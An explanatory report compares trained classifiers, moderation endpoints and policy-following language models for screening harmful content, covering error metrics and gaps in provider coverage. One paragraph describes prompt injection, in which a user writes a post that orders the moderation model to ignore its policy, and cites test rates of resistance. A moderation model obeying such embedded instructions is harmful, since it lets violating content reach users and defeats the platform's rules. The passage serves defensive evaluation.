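# Screening harmful content with multimodal foundation-model APIs or with trained classifiers

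## What automated moderation decides and how its errors are counted

Content moderation is the work that a website or app does to keep material that breaks its rules away from its users. The rules normally ban everything illegal, as well as other material such as graphic violence, harassment, nudity and spam. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the European Union to enforce their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Those terms differ between services. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, notes that X, formerly Twitter, permits consensual adult nudity, while another service might ban all nudity.

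Software now makes a large share of moderation decisions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects the decisions that platforms must report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. For the six months to early September 2026, it held 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms, 43% of them fully automated.

The most obvious reason to automate moderation is volume. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in that quarter. Human review is also expensive, and it harms the people who do it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes outsourced workers who look at distressing material for as little as $1.80 an hour. For years automation mostly meant spam filters, lists of banned words and tools that find copies of known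 images. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for the digital-rights group EFF, identifies 2020 as the turning point, when the pandemic suddenly cut the number of human moderators and platforms used AI to fill the gap. Platforms kept relying on AI after the emergency, and in March 2026 Meta was preparing to use fewer outside moderators and more tools built on large language models, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

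### What happens to a post

Ofcom talked with six companies over two years, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble, and used what it learned to outline a simplified path that a post follows. When a user uploads a photo, software compares it with databases of material already known to be illegal or banned, especially images of child sexual abuse, and blocks it if it is a copy. Otherwise the photo goes live, typically within seconds. Just before or after that, a classifier checks it for possible violations that aren't in the databases. Users who see the photo can also report it.

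The service allows most posts. If the software is confident enough that a post breaks a rule, it may block or remove the post automatically, which is routine for spam. It may instead limit the post by pushing it down users' feeds, blurring it behind a warning or restricting it to adults, or it may send the post to a human moderator. Services differ in whether the post stays visible while it waits for review. Leaving it up avoids wrongly removing acceptable posts, but more people see the ones that break the rules.

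The wait matters because there are nearly always posts in the queue. Ofcom gives the example of one post that is very probably vicious hate speech, with 100 viewers an hour, and another that may be mildly harmful, with 10,000 an hour and rising. A moderator can review only one of them first. The classifier's confidence helps set the order, so a screening system affects what users see even where humans make every final decision.

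Users can usually appeal when a platform removes their post. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally under the EU's rules. The error rate across all decisions is probably lower, because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong. There is no comparable count of the violating posts that the software misses. Unless the platform also checks a random sample by hand, moderators see only the posts that a classifier or a user has flagged, and violating posts that neither flags stay online uncounted.

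### Two kinds of system, and what providers claim

A developer can choose between two kinds of system to examine new posts. The older kind is the trained classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to detect a fixed set of content types, such as nudity or toxic comments. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, is a well-known one for text. (An API lets a developer's program send content to a provider's software and get an answer back.) Large platforms train their own classifiers. Smaller ones, as Ofcom notes, may lack the staff and data for that, so they turn to vendors and then have to adapt the product to their own rules.

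The newer kind is a service built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted or instructed for many tasks. The foundation models covered here are multimodal, which means they take text together with images or video. Some providers sell or give away a moderation endpoint, a ready-made service that returns scores for a fixed list of harm categories. OpenAI's is free and accepts text and images. Alternatively, a developer can use a prompted model, giving a general-purpose model such as Google's Gemini a written policy and a piece of content and asking whether the content breaks the policy.

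Providers claim that these newer services cover more policies, that they read context better and that they make fewer errors.

Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* says that Gemini can analyse text, images, video and audio, and can apply customer-defined policies. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced image input for some categories and two new text categories for advice on wrongdoing. Broad coverage is useful because a standard list of harms leaves a lot out. Apart from a catch-all for other breaches of terms, the violations that platforms report most often to the EU database are unsafe or prohibited products and infringements of consumer information rules, and OpenAI's list has no category for either.

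The claim about context mostly concerns tone and purpose. Google Cloud says Gemini can identify sarcasm and hate speech disguised as humour, and can allow for exceptions such as satire. Filters that look for particular words fail here because the same words can be used to attack someone or to answer an attack. People quote hate speech when they reply to it, and members of a group reclaim slurs that others have used against them.

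OpenAI, Google Cloud and Meta all claim improved accuracy, but they use different baselines. OpenAI called its 2024 model more accurate than its earlier moderation model, which also ran on GPT. Google Cloud promises more accurate decisions than text-only models give. Meta reports that the newest language models it has tested make fewer mistakes than its current combination of automation and human reviewers. None of these statements shows whether a multimodal service is better than a good trained image classifier at the same job.

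### Counting the errors

A screening system can make two kinds of error. It can flag a post that the policy allows (a false positive) or let through a post that breaks the policy (a false negative). Many false positives amount to over-moderation, which harms people by removing their legitimate speech. York and McSherry give the example of human rights documentation lost to the automated removal of extremist content. Many false negatives amount to under-moderation, which leaves users exposed to abuse that the policy prohibits. Hartmann and colleagues stress that either error does more damage when it repeatedly affects the same groups.

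Most systems return a score, and the developer picks a threshold, the score above which a post counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent posts. A service can set more than one threshold, for example automatically removing posts that score above 0.95 and sending those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a moderator. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

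If a prompted model answers only yes or no, the wording of the instruction serves as the threshold. Google Cloud's sample instruction for a safety filter includes the line "If you are unsure, say safe", which makes the filter more likely to let content through.

To count errors, a tester runs the system on posts that people have already labelled and sorts the posts into four groups: violating posts the system flagged (true positives, TP), acceptable posts it flagged (false positives, FP), acceptable posts it passed (true negatives, TN) and violating posts it passed (false negatives, FN). The usual measures are all calculated from the number of posts in each group. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the formulas.

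| Measure | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of violating posts that the system flags |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − recall | Share of violating posts that it lets through |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of acceptable posts that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged posts that really violate |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | One number that is low if either precision or recall is low |
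| ROC AUC | Area under the curve of recall against false positive rate | Chance that a random violating post scores above a random acceptable one |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | Precision averaged over all levels of recall |

ROC AUC and AUPRC do not require a chosen threshold. The tester varies the threshold across its whole range and measures the area under the resulting curve. This needs a score for each item, so nobody can compute either measure properly for a prompted model that answers only yes or no.

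A system that scores posts at random has a ROC AUC of 0.5 on any test set, but its AUPRC equals the share of violating items, as Saito and Rehmsmeier point out. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a test set where half the posts violate, but fifty times the chance level on a stream where one post in a hundred does. Readers need the share of violating items to interpret an AUPRC, and providers do not always supply it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each of its 13 categories without printing that share next to it.

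Researchers disagree about which of the two areas to trust when violations are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour the precision-recall curve, because a ROC curve can look good even when most flags are wrong. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that as a general rule. They prove that correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring items raises ROC AUC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the pair is near the top of the ranking. AUPRC therefore suits a platform that acts only on its highest-scoring posts, but it gives little weight to low-scoring violations, which matter most when a single miss could do serious harm. McDermott and colleagues also show that tuning a model for AUPRC can favour groups in which violations are common over groups in which they are rare. That could matter to a platform that pools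 many countries in one test set.

All these measures treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree about labels. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had three annotators sort each of 240,000 randomly chosen tweets into hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4% of them. The remaining 6.6% is much larger than the share of tweets that were hateful, which averaged 0.7%. In 2025, Meta's measured rate of nudity rose largely because the company had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

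### Why precision falls when violations are rare

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 (1%) violate its policy. A moderation system with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 9,000 of the violating posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 acceptable ones. About 15% of the 58,500 flagged posts are therefore violations.

On a test set of 10,000 items, half of them violating, the same system flags 4,500 violations and only 250 acceptable items, so its precision is about 95%. The table also includes a better system, with the same recall and a false positive rate of 1%.

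| | Violations flagged | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live stream, false positive rate 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 0.26 |
| Live stream, false positive rate 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.62 |
| Balanced test, false positive rate 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 |
| Balanced test, false positive rate 1% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 0.94 |

The ratio of correct to wrong flags equals recall divided by the false positive rate, multiplied by the ratio of violating to acceptable posts. In the example, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 5%, so the first factor is 18. The balanced test has one violating post for each acceptable one, which gives 18 correct flags for each wrong one. The live stream has one for every 99, which gives 18 correct flags for every 99 wrong ones. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is not useful here because the system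 scores about 95% on the live stream, while a system that never flags anything scores 99%.

One violation in a hundred may be a high estimate. In HateDay, 0.7% of tweets are hateful, and at that rate the same system's precision would be about 11%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and graphic violence at 0.20–0.21%. Those shares exclude whatever Meta removed before anyone saw it. Precision on removals can still be far higher than precision on flags, since a platform can require a very high score before it removes a post automatically and have people check the rest. Meta reports precision on removals of about 91% for Facebook, but does not disclose how many violations stayed up.

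The conversion assumes that recall and the false positive rate carry over from the test to the live stream, and they may not. Benchmark builders favor hard cases, such as satire or medical nudity. A live stream consists mostly of ordinary posts, such as birthday greetings and food photos, which few systems misclassify, so its false positive rate can be well below the benchmark's. The rate can also be higher if the stream contains a lot of difficult material that the benchmark lacked. In HateDay, offensive but not hateful posts outnumbered hateful ones by between 2.5 and 19 times, depending on the language, and detectors often ranked them near the top. This, together with the rarity of hateful posts, helps explain why Tonneau and colleagues measured an average precision (a form of AUPRC) of 9.4% on their random sample and 40% on academic datasets.

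Readers of a balanced benchmark should therefore look for recall and the false positive rate, then recalculate precision for their own stream. Precision and F1 from a balanced test apply only to that mix of posts, and they understate differences that matter in live use. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raises F1 on the balanced set only from 0.92 to 0.94, which could be mistaken for noise, but on a million live posts the system wrongly flags 39,600 fewer acceptable ones. Reaching 90% precision on that stream at the same recall would require a false positive rate of about 0.1%. A benchmark with 500 acceptable items is too small to measure that rate, because a system that accurate would wrongly flag an average of only 0.5 items.

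## How the systems reach a decision

A screening system's errors depend partly on where the platform's policy enters the process. A trained classifier learns the policy indirectly, from examples that people have labelled, while a prompted model receives it as text with each post. Developers can choose from four main designs.

| Design | Where the policy is | What comes out | What a policy edit requires |
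|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | In the labels of the training examples | A score for each label | New labels and retraining |
| Moderation endpoint | In the provider's training examples | A score for each category on the provider's list | New thresholds or extra rules; only the provider can change a category |
| Prompted model | In the instructions | A written answer | New wording |
| Model trained to apply any policy | In the instructions | A verdict with reasoning, or a score for each rule | New wording |

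OpenAI's guide to its moderation endpoint includes an example of a single frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. Whether the frame breaks a rule depends on the platform. A film forum would presumably allow it, while an app for small children might not.

### Trained classifiers

Suppose a platform wants to detect violent images. Its staff turn the policy into labelling instructions, and annotators follow these to mark thousands of images as violent or not. Engineers then train a model with two parts. The encoder converts an image into a long list of numbers, z, that represents its features. The classification head turns those numbers into a score for each label. A common form is

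score for label k = σ(w_k · z + b_k)

where w_k is a list of weights for that label, b_k is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights, and usually the encoder too, to bring the scores closer to the annotators' labels. After that the weights stay fixed, and the model produces all its scores in one pass, which makes it fast and cheap.

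OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a trained classifier infers the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The policy text itself is never an input. If the annotators marked every battle scene as violent, real or staged, the war film will get a high score. If they marked staged scenes as acceptable, the classifier may learn to give film stills lower scores, but only if the stills look different from real scenes, for example in their lighting.

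This also makes policy changes laborious. A platform that decides to allow film violence has to relabel its film stills, probably collect more of them, and retrain the model. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) write in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, a paper from Meta, that retraining a multimodal system typically takes weeks, and that platforms maintain hundreds of changing policies. Making an existing label stricter or more lenient is much less work, because the platform can move the threshold.

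### A moderation endpoint on a foundation model

OpenAI's omni-moderation, released in September 2024, is also a trained classifier, because it learned its fixed list of categories from labelled examples. OpenAI counts the models in its Moderation API among "traditional safety classifiers". It built omni-moderation on the foundation model GPT-4o, so a single classifier can handle both text and images. This base differs from that of ordinary classifiers only in degree, since many of them also start from an encoder pretrained on other data.

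OpenAI's developer information from June 2026 describes the training as a repeating loop of de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert annotation and targeted synthetic data. For details, it refers developers to *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an older paper on a text-only predecessor.

The main difficulty was that violations are rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so 100,000 random prompts would give a model only about 17 hateful threats to learn from. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. They took a large random sample of production data, masked personal information and scored everything with their latest model. They picked some items at random, some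 with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This method found up to 22 times as many undesired examples as random sampling and improved performance on rare categories by up to ten times.

To check the labels, auditors reviewed ten items per category that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%. They did not use the overall rate of agreement with annotators, which would have been high simply because almost every item was harmless. The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. It then listed the items whose labels did not match the model's predictions. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample from this list was mislabelled, annotators relabelled the whole list.

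Synthetic data filled some of the remaining gaps. Little public data on self-harm existed, so GPT-3 wrote the first examples from templates that specified such things as the narrator's age and the writing level. Other synthetic examples addressed bias in an earlier version of the model, which had confidently classified the phrase "black women." as hateful. Markov and colleagues generated sentences of the form "X is selfish". These were hateful when X was a demographic group and harmless when X was an object, such as a "black blanket". Adding 69,000 of these sentences raised the model's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, probably because the model learned from the contrast that neither an insult nor the name of a group is hateful by itself.

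More synthetic data was not always better. When the team added automatically labelled text amounting to twice the existing training set, performance fell. Public datasets were also a mixed blessing, because models trained on them did badly on OpenAI's own traffic, where texts were usually much longer. To make the public data more useful, Markov and colleagues added a component called a critic, which gives each text a number. They trained the critic to make the average number for public texts differ as much as possible from the average for production texts, and trained the encoder to shrink that gap while still classifying correctly. In symbols, the encoder and the classification head minimise

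L_c + λ · max L_d

where L_c is the classification error, L_d is the gap between the two averages, the maximum is over the critic's settings, and λ is 0.01. This pushes the encoder towards features that work on both kinds of text.

### What a score of 0.8 means

The violence category in omni-moderation covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", so a high score is correct for a film frame that shows people fighting. The score expresses confidence that the image belongs in the category. It does not indicate how bloody the scene is or whether anyone was really hurt. OpenAI says it calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood that content belongs in the category, so if the calibration holds, about four in five items that score 0.8 depict violence.

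A film forum can't separate footage of a real killing from a well-made film scene by raising its violence threshold. Both belong in the category, and a good detector gives both a high score. A threshold of 0.95 would mostly let through images in which the violence is hard to make out. To tell the two apart, the forum needs information that the violence score does not contain.

Markov and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2022. Under their taxonomy, "I will kill you" counts as violence, although it may be acceptable in fiction. They made some exceptions, such as sex education, hate speech quoted for commentary, and neutral depictions of violence in context. OpenAI's current description of the violence category mentions no such exception. OpenAI defines the categories, and developers with a different policy have to work around them. The film forum could, for example, ignore the violence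 score in threads about films and send high-scoring images from other threads to a moderator.

### Prompted models

With a prompted model, the developer writes the exception into the instructions. Nobody has to label training examples for that policy, but the developer still needs some labelled posts to check how well the model works. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

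The simplest approach is to send the whole policy and ask for one verdict. Alternatively, the developer can split the policy into yes/no questions and combine the answers with fixed rules in ordinary code. Three questions would be enough for a basic policy on violence:

| Question | Answer for the film frame |
|---|---|
| A. Does the image show death, violence or physical injury? | Yes |
| B. Is the scene staged, as in a film or a game? | Yes |
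| C. Does the post praise or call for real violence? | No |

The film forum could remove a post if C is true, or if A is true and B is false. That rule allows the frame. A children's app could use the same questions but remove anything for which A or C is true, which removes the frame. The model detects the same things in both cases, so whether the frame is a violation depends only on the rule.

Splitting the policy into questions lets a moderator see which answer led to a removal. A platform that stores the answers can also change its rule and recalculate old decisions without running the model again, as long as the new rule needs no new question.

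The drawback is that errors accumulate. Suppose a rule applies only if three answers are all "yes", and the model answers each question correctly for 95% of violating posts. If the errors are independent, the rule catches about 86% of violations. False positives also add up across rules. If each of a policy's ten rules wrongly flags 2% of acceptable posts, the policy wrongly flags about 18% of them, or fewer if the rules tend to flag the same posts.

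The moderation company Zentropi warns in *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) that when a developer puts several questions in one prompt, the answer to one can affect the answer to another. Asking each question separately avoids this, but the cost and the delay grow with the number of questions.

In the film example, question B is the hard one because a frame from a realistic war film can look just like a news photograph. Rewording the policy won't change that, so the developer has to give the model more context, such as the caption or the thread's title. Missing context can also make harmful content look innocent. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, a post for the video-generation company Runway, notes that a single frame may seem fine but still be a problem in the context of the full video.

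### Models trained to apply any policy

Some newer models are specifically trained to apply a written policy supplied as input. In October 2025, OpenAI released two of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with open weights that anyone can download and run. OpenAI developed them from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts under a given policy. A developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI's examples of possible policies include a gaming forum's rule about posts on cheating and a review site's rule about fake reviews, neither of which fits a standard list of harms.

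The extra training seems to help. In an internal test reported in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded on 46.3% of items, against 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model it came from. Scores on this kind of test can be low even when a model is accurate on each policy. For example, with ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right on only about 48% of items, if its errors were independent.

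OpenAI's report states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy text, and that they may be worth the effort for more complex risks. A written policy is most useful when those examples don't exist yet, for instance because the harm is new or the rule has just changed. OpenAI used this approach in March 2026, when it published teen-safety policies as prompts that developers could use without waiting for a new model (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

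However, reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power, even though the company uses smaller classifiers to decide which content needs it. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the developer's policy. The reasoning can help a developer find an ambiguous rule, but it isn't proof of why the model reached its verdict.

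Another weakness is that the policy and the post go into the same input, so a user can write a post that includes instructions to the model, such as an order to ignore the policy. OpenAI tested a similar situation in a chat setting, with a user message designed to make the model write a phrase that a higher-ranking message had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard followed the higher-ranking message in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the models they came from. The rates for real posts could differ considerably, so a platform whose users want to evade its rules should run its own test.

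### Decision models

A reasoning model may generate hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and each token requires another pass through the network. In autumn 2026, several companies released "decision models", which take instructions in plain language and return only scores for a set of answers the developer defined in advance, without generating text.

The startup TypeSafe AI began the trend on September 14, 2026 with its model Jev. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by the company's founder (Almeida, 2026), describes Jev as two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than existing language models on suitable tasks, and says it "can't" hallucinate. Jev cannot produce an answer outside the permitted set, but it can still choose the wrong answer from that set. *New AI Decision Models May Change Content Moderation* (Sizov, 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that OpenAI and Amazon soon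 followed with competing models.

In October, the company Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B, a small decision model for moderation. According to Sizov, it applies a written policy to a message in under 50 milliseconds. This speed matters most for live chat. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak write that chat services have long relied on fixed classifiers because generative models take seconds for each check (*Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, 2026).

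Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, a page about a smaller model in the same family, explains how such a model can be both fast and flexible. The input is a single string that lists the categories, each preceded by a marker, followed by the post. An encoder processes the whole string, and the model calculates one score from the encoder's state at each marker. This design is close to that of an ordinary trained classifier, which has an encoder and one score per label. But PolicyLM takes each label's text as part of the input instead of storing a fixed set of weights for the label, so a developer can add a category by typing it in.

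Baseten warns that changing a single rule in the policy may not change PolicyLM-1B's verdict, because the model decides mostly from the content and does not follow each clause closely. If a film forum added the line "violence in films is allowed", its film discussions might still score as high as before. PolicyLM-1.7B may follow individual rules more closely, but its launch post gives no test results on this.

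Zentropi's "steerability" benchmark is meant to measure how well models follow a developer's rules. *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports scores of 0.766 for Zentropi's decision model CoPE-B-S1, 0.622 for Jev and 0.045 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. Zentropi designed the benchmark and sells access to CoPE-B-S1, so the ranking needs outside confirmation. Still, differences this large suggest that developers who edit a policy should test whether the model follows the change, using posts that the old and new versions treat differently.

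CoPE-B-S1 also reduces the computation needed for long policies by processing a fixed policy once and reusing the result for each new post. It answers several policy questions in one pass, and Zentropi says it trained the model to keep those answers independent. But the company suggests re-asking questions separately when the answers have low confidence and the action is sensitive, so the answers probably still influence each other somewhat.

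Neither gpt-oss-safeguard nor PolicyLM-1B can process the film frame, because both accept only text. Some other small models accept images. McDowell reports that Runway chose Zentropi's CoPE-B to check video frames while a user watches them being generated. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters that accepts text, images or both. According to its listing on FriendliAI, Shieldstral returns a yes/no answer with a confidence score, and developers can apply their own threshold to that score.

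### Describing the content first and judging it second

Another way to apply a text-only model to an image is to have a multimodal model describe the image first. Ahmed and colleagues built on this idea in Summarize, Judge, Refine, a system they published in September 2026. A "Content Model" turns images, video and text into a written summary. A "Policy Model" then receives only the summary and the policy, and decides whether there is a violation. When the policy changes, engineers should in principle have to retrain only the Policy Model, whose text inputs are much easier to work with than video.

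The researchers tested the system on misleading advertisements, meaning ads whose landing page does not deliver what the ad promises. The Content Model writes separate summaries of the ad and of the page, and the Policy Model compares them. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The Content Model summarises the training ads.
2. Another model writes altered summaries, for example by adding a false promise to the description of an honest ad. Making the same change to a real video would be far harder.
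3. The Policy Model trains on the real and altered summaries.
4. The Content Model writes 16 different summaries of each ad, and the Policy Model judges all of them. A summary earns a reward of 1 if it leads to the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the more successful kinds of summary more likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how a summary compares with the other 15. The system subtracts the group's average reward from the summary's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If 12 of the 16 summaries lead to the correct verdict, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful summary gets +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The failures get the larger adjustment because they are rarer. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model helps keep the summaries readable and accurate.

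The training set had about 120,000 ads, most of them labelled by a larger model, and the test set had about 2,000 ads with labels that experts had corrected. All the systems used the same family of language model.

| System | Honest ads passed | Misleading ads caught | F1, honest ads | F1, misleading ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model with reasoning, no training | 52.4% | 96.7% | 64.1 | 91.8 |
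| Multimodal model trained directly on the labels | 73.9% | 93.4% | 75.3 | 92.9 |
| Summary, then verdict, no training | 51.7% | 97.8% | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Summary, then verdict, only the Policy Model trained | 73.1% | 92.9% | 74.2 | 92.5 |
| Full system, three rounds | 80.5% | 93.3% | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Full system, no real misleading ads in training | 78.0% | 93.6% | 78.2 | 93.6 |

The prompted model wrongly flagged almost half of the honest ads. It also caught more misleading ads than any other system except the untrained two-step version, so part of its weaker performance may come from applying the policy more strictly rather than from poorer judgment. The full system and the directly trained model are easier to compare because both caught about 93% of misleading ads. The full system wrongly flagged 19% of honest ads, and the directly trained model flagged 26%.

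Separating description from judgment did not help by itself. The gains came from training, since the untrained two-step system performed about as well as the prompted model. The last row of the table is probably the most useful to a platform with a new rule, because it shows that the system can work almost as well when every violation in its training data is synthetic. By contrast, automatically labelled synthetic text made Markov and colleagues' classifier worse, but they already had a large set of good labels, and synthetic examples help more where real ones are missing.

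The results cover one task on one company's internal data. The precision and recall figures imply that misleading ads made up about 77% of the weighted test set, so precision would be much lower if most ads were not misleading. Running two models also costs more than running one. Ahmed and colleagues used the same large model in both roles and left the use of a smaller, cheaper Policy Model to future work.

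They also did not test how the design handles a change to an existing policy, which is where it should have its biggest advantage. The Policy Model can use only what the Content Model's summary mentions, and the Content Model is trained to emphasise whatever mattered under the old policy. If the summary of the war-film frame mentions gunfire and a wounded soldier but not the signs that the scene comes from a film, a new exception for films will have no effect until engineers retrain the Content Model too.

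## What the providers' documents say is covered

A moderation service's policy coverage is the share of a platform's rules, and of the input types they apply to, that the service can check. A platform needs to know this before it considers how accurate the service is. A rule against hate speech, for example, has to be covered for text, images and video, because users can post hate in any of them. Providers' category lists are good evidence of what a service leaves out, since a company has little reason to hide a feature that works, but weaker evidence of what it catches, because a listed category can still work badly.

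### OpenAI's 13 categories

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists 13 categories for omni-moderation. Six apply to both images and text: sexual content, violence, graphic violence, and three self-harm categories (general, statements of intent, and instructions). The other seven apply only to text: harassment, threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate, illicit advice, violent illicit advice, and sexual content involving minors.

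The definitions are narrower than the category names suggest. The hate category covers only hate based on attributes such as race, religion or disability, so an attack on chess players counts as harassment. The illicit category covers advice or instructions on how to break the law, such as "how to shoplift", so a user who boasts about shoplifting may fall outside it.

A lot of hate and harassment is in pictures, such as a swastika, a meme containing a slur, or a photo edited to humiliate a classmate. Omni-moderation checks pictures only for sex, violence and self-harm. A developer could extract the meme's text with text-recognition software and submit it as text, but that would not catch the swastika or the edited photo.

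When OpenAI launched *omni-moderation* in September 2024, it said it was working to support images in more categories. The information sheet it published in June 2026 still listed the same categories for images, and the model's page offers only the original version.

The model does not accept audio or video either. A developer can transcribe the speech in a video and submit still frames as images of up to 20 MB each, but this leaves out movement and the order of events. A free account is limited to 5,000 requests a day, enough for about 83 minutes of video at one frame per second and one frame per request. The highest paid tier allows 5,000 requests a minute.

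### When a score of 0 does not mean "safe"

According to OpenAI, omni-moderation gives an image sent without text a score of 0 in every category that doesn't support images, and hate is one of those categories. The response still includes an entry for all 13 categories. If a user uploads a photo of a swastika flag with no caption, the developer therefore sees "false" and a score of 0 for hate, the same result a harmless photo would get. A platform that publishes everything the model doesn't flag would publish the photo, and anyone who later read its logs could wrongly conclude that its users had never posted a hateful image.

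The response includes the information needed to avoid this mistake. Its category_applied_input_types field lists the kinds of input behind each score. In OpenAI's sample response for the war-film frame, the list for violence contains "image", and the list for hate is empty. An empty list means that the model did not check the image for that category.

Users cannot reliably identify unsupported categories by looking for scores of exactly 0, because in the same sample those categories have tiny positive scores. Threatening harassment, which the model did not check the image for, has a score of 0.0022, while self-harm, which it did check for, has 0.0011. The two scores alone do not show which category the model checked.

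A caption makes the problem harder to notice. If the user posts the flag with the words "good morning", the hate score applies only to the words. The list of input types should contain "text", so a program that only looks for empty lists would treat the whole post as checked. The developer has to confirm that "image" is on the list, record "not checked" as a separate result, and use another tool for the rules that omni-moderation can't apply to pictures.

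### Images of child sexual abuse

The category for sexual content involving minors accepts only text, so it cannot check images for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI prohibits developers from ever sending it known CSAM and from sending suspected CSAM to omni-moderation. Approved organisations can use a separate OpenAI classifier to check images for CSAM.

OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends perceptual hash matching, in which software reduces each image to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This works even if the file has been resized or compressed. The platform needs both the matching software, such as PhotoDNA, and a list of fingerprints from an organisation such as NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation. The list won't include new abuse images, so OpenAI also points developers to specialised classifiers. Platforms that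 accept public uploads should run these checks before they send anything to a general moderation endpoint, because they can't know beforehand what an upload shows.

OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* that it reports every instance of CSAM, including uploads, to NCMEC and immediately bans the associated accounts. A platform could therefore lose its access. OpenAI advises developers to attach an anonymous identifier for each end user to their requests where the service supports this, which makes it less likely that one user's abuse disrupts access for the whole organisation.

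Microsoft and Amazon have the same gap as OpenAI. Microsoft prohibits customers from using its moderation service to detect illegal images of child exploitation, and Amazon states that its image moderation does not detect whether an image contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

### Four other services

Amazon Rekognition, an image and video service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, is the closest of the four to a mature trained classifier. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, it detects explicit and suggestive content, violence, weapons, visually disturbing content, drugs, alcohol, tobacco, hate symbols, gambling and rude gestures. Its labels have up to three levels of detail. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* describes a scheme that divides hate symbols into Nazi, white supremacist and extremist ones, and treats self-harm as a type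 of graphic violence. Rekognition can also mark an image as animated or illustrated, so a platform could allow violent cartoons and ban violent photographs, but this would not help with the war-film frame, which looks like a photograph.

Rekognition gives each label a confidence from 0 to 100. According to AWS's *ModerationLabel* reference, it leaves out labels below 50 unless the developer changes the setting. Content can therefore be present even if its label is missing. The service accepts images and stored videos of up to six hours, but it does not moderate written posts. In October 2023, AWS introduced adapters, which tune the moderation model on a customer's own images (AWS, 2023). For content outside the standard list, customers can train a separate model, starting with tens of images per label. AWS closed bulk image analysis and streaming video to new customers on April 30, 2026,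 but the other features remain available, according to its *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*.

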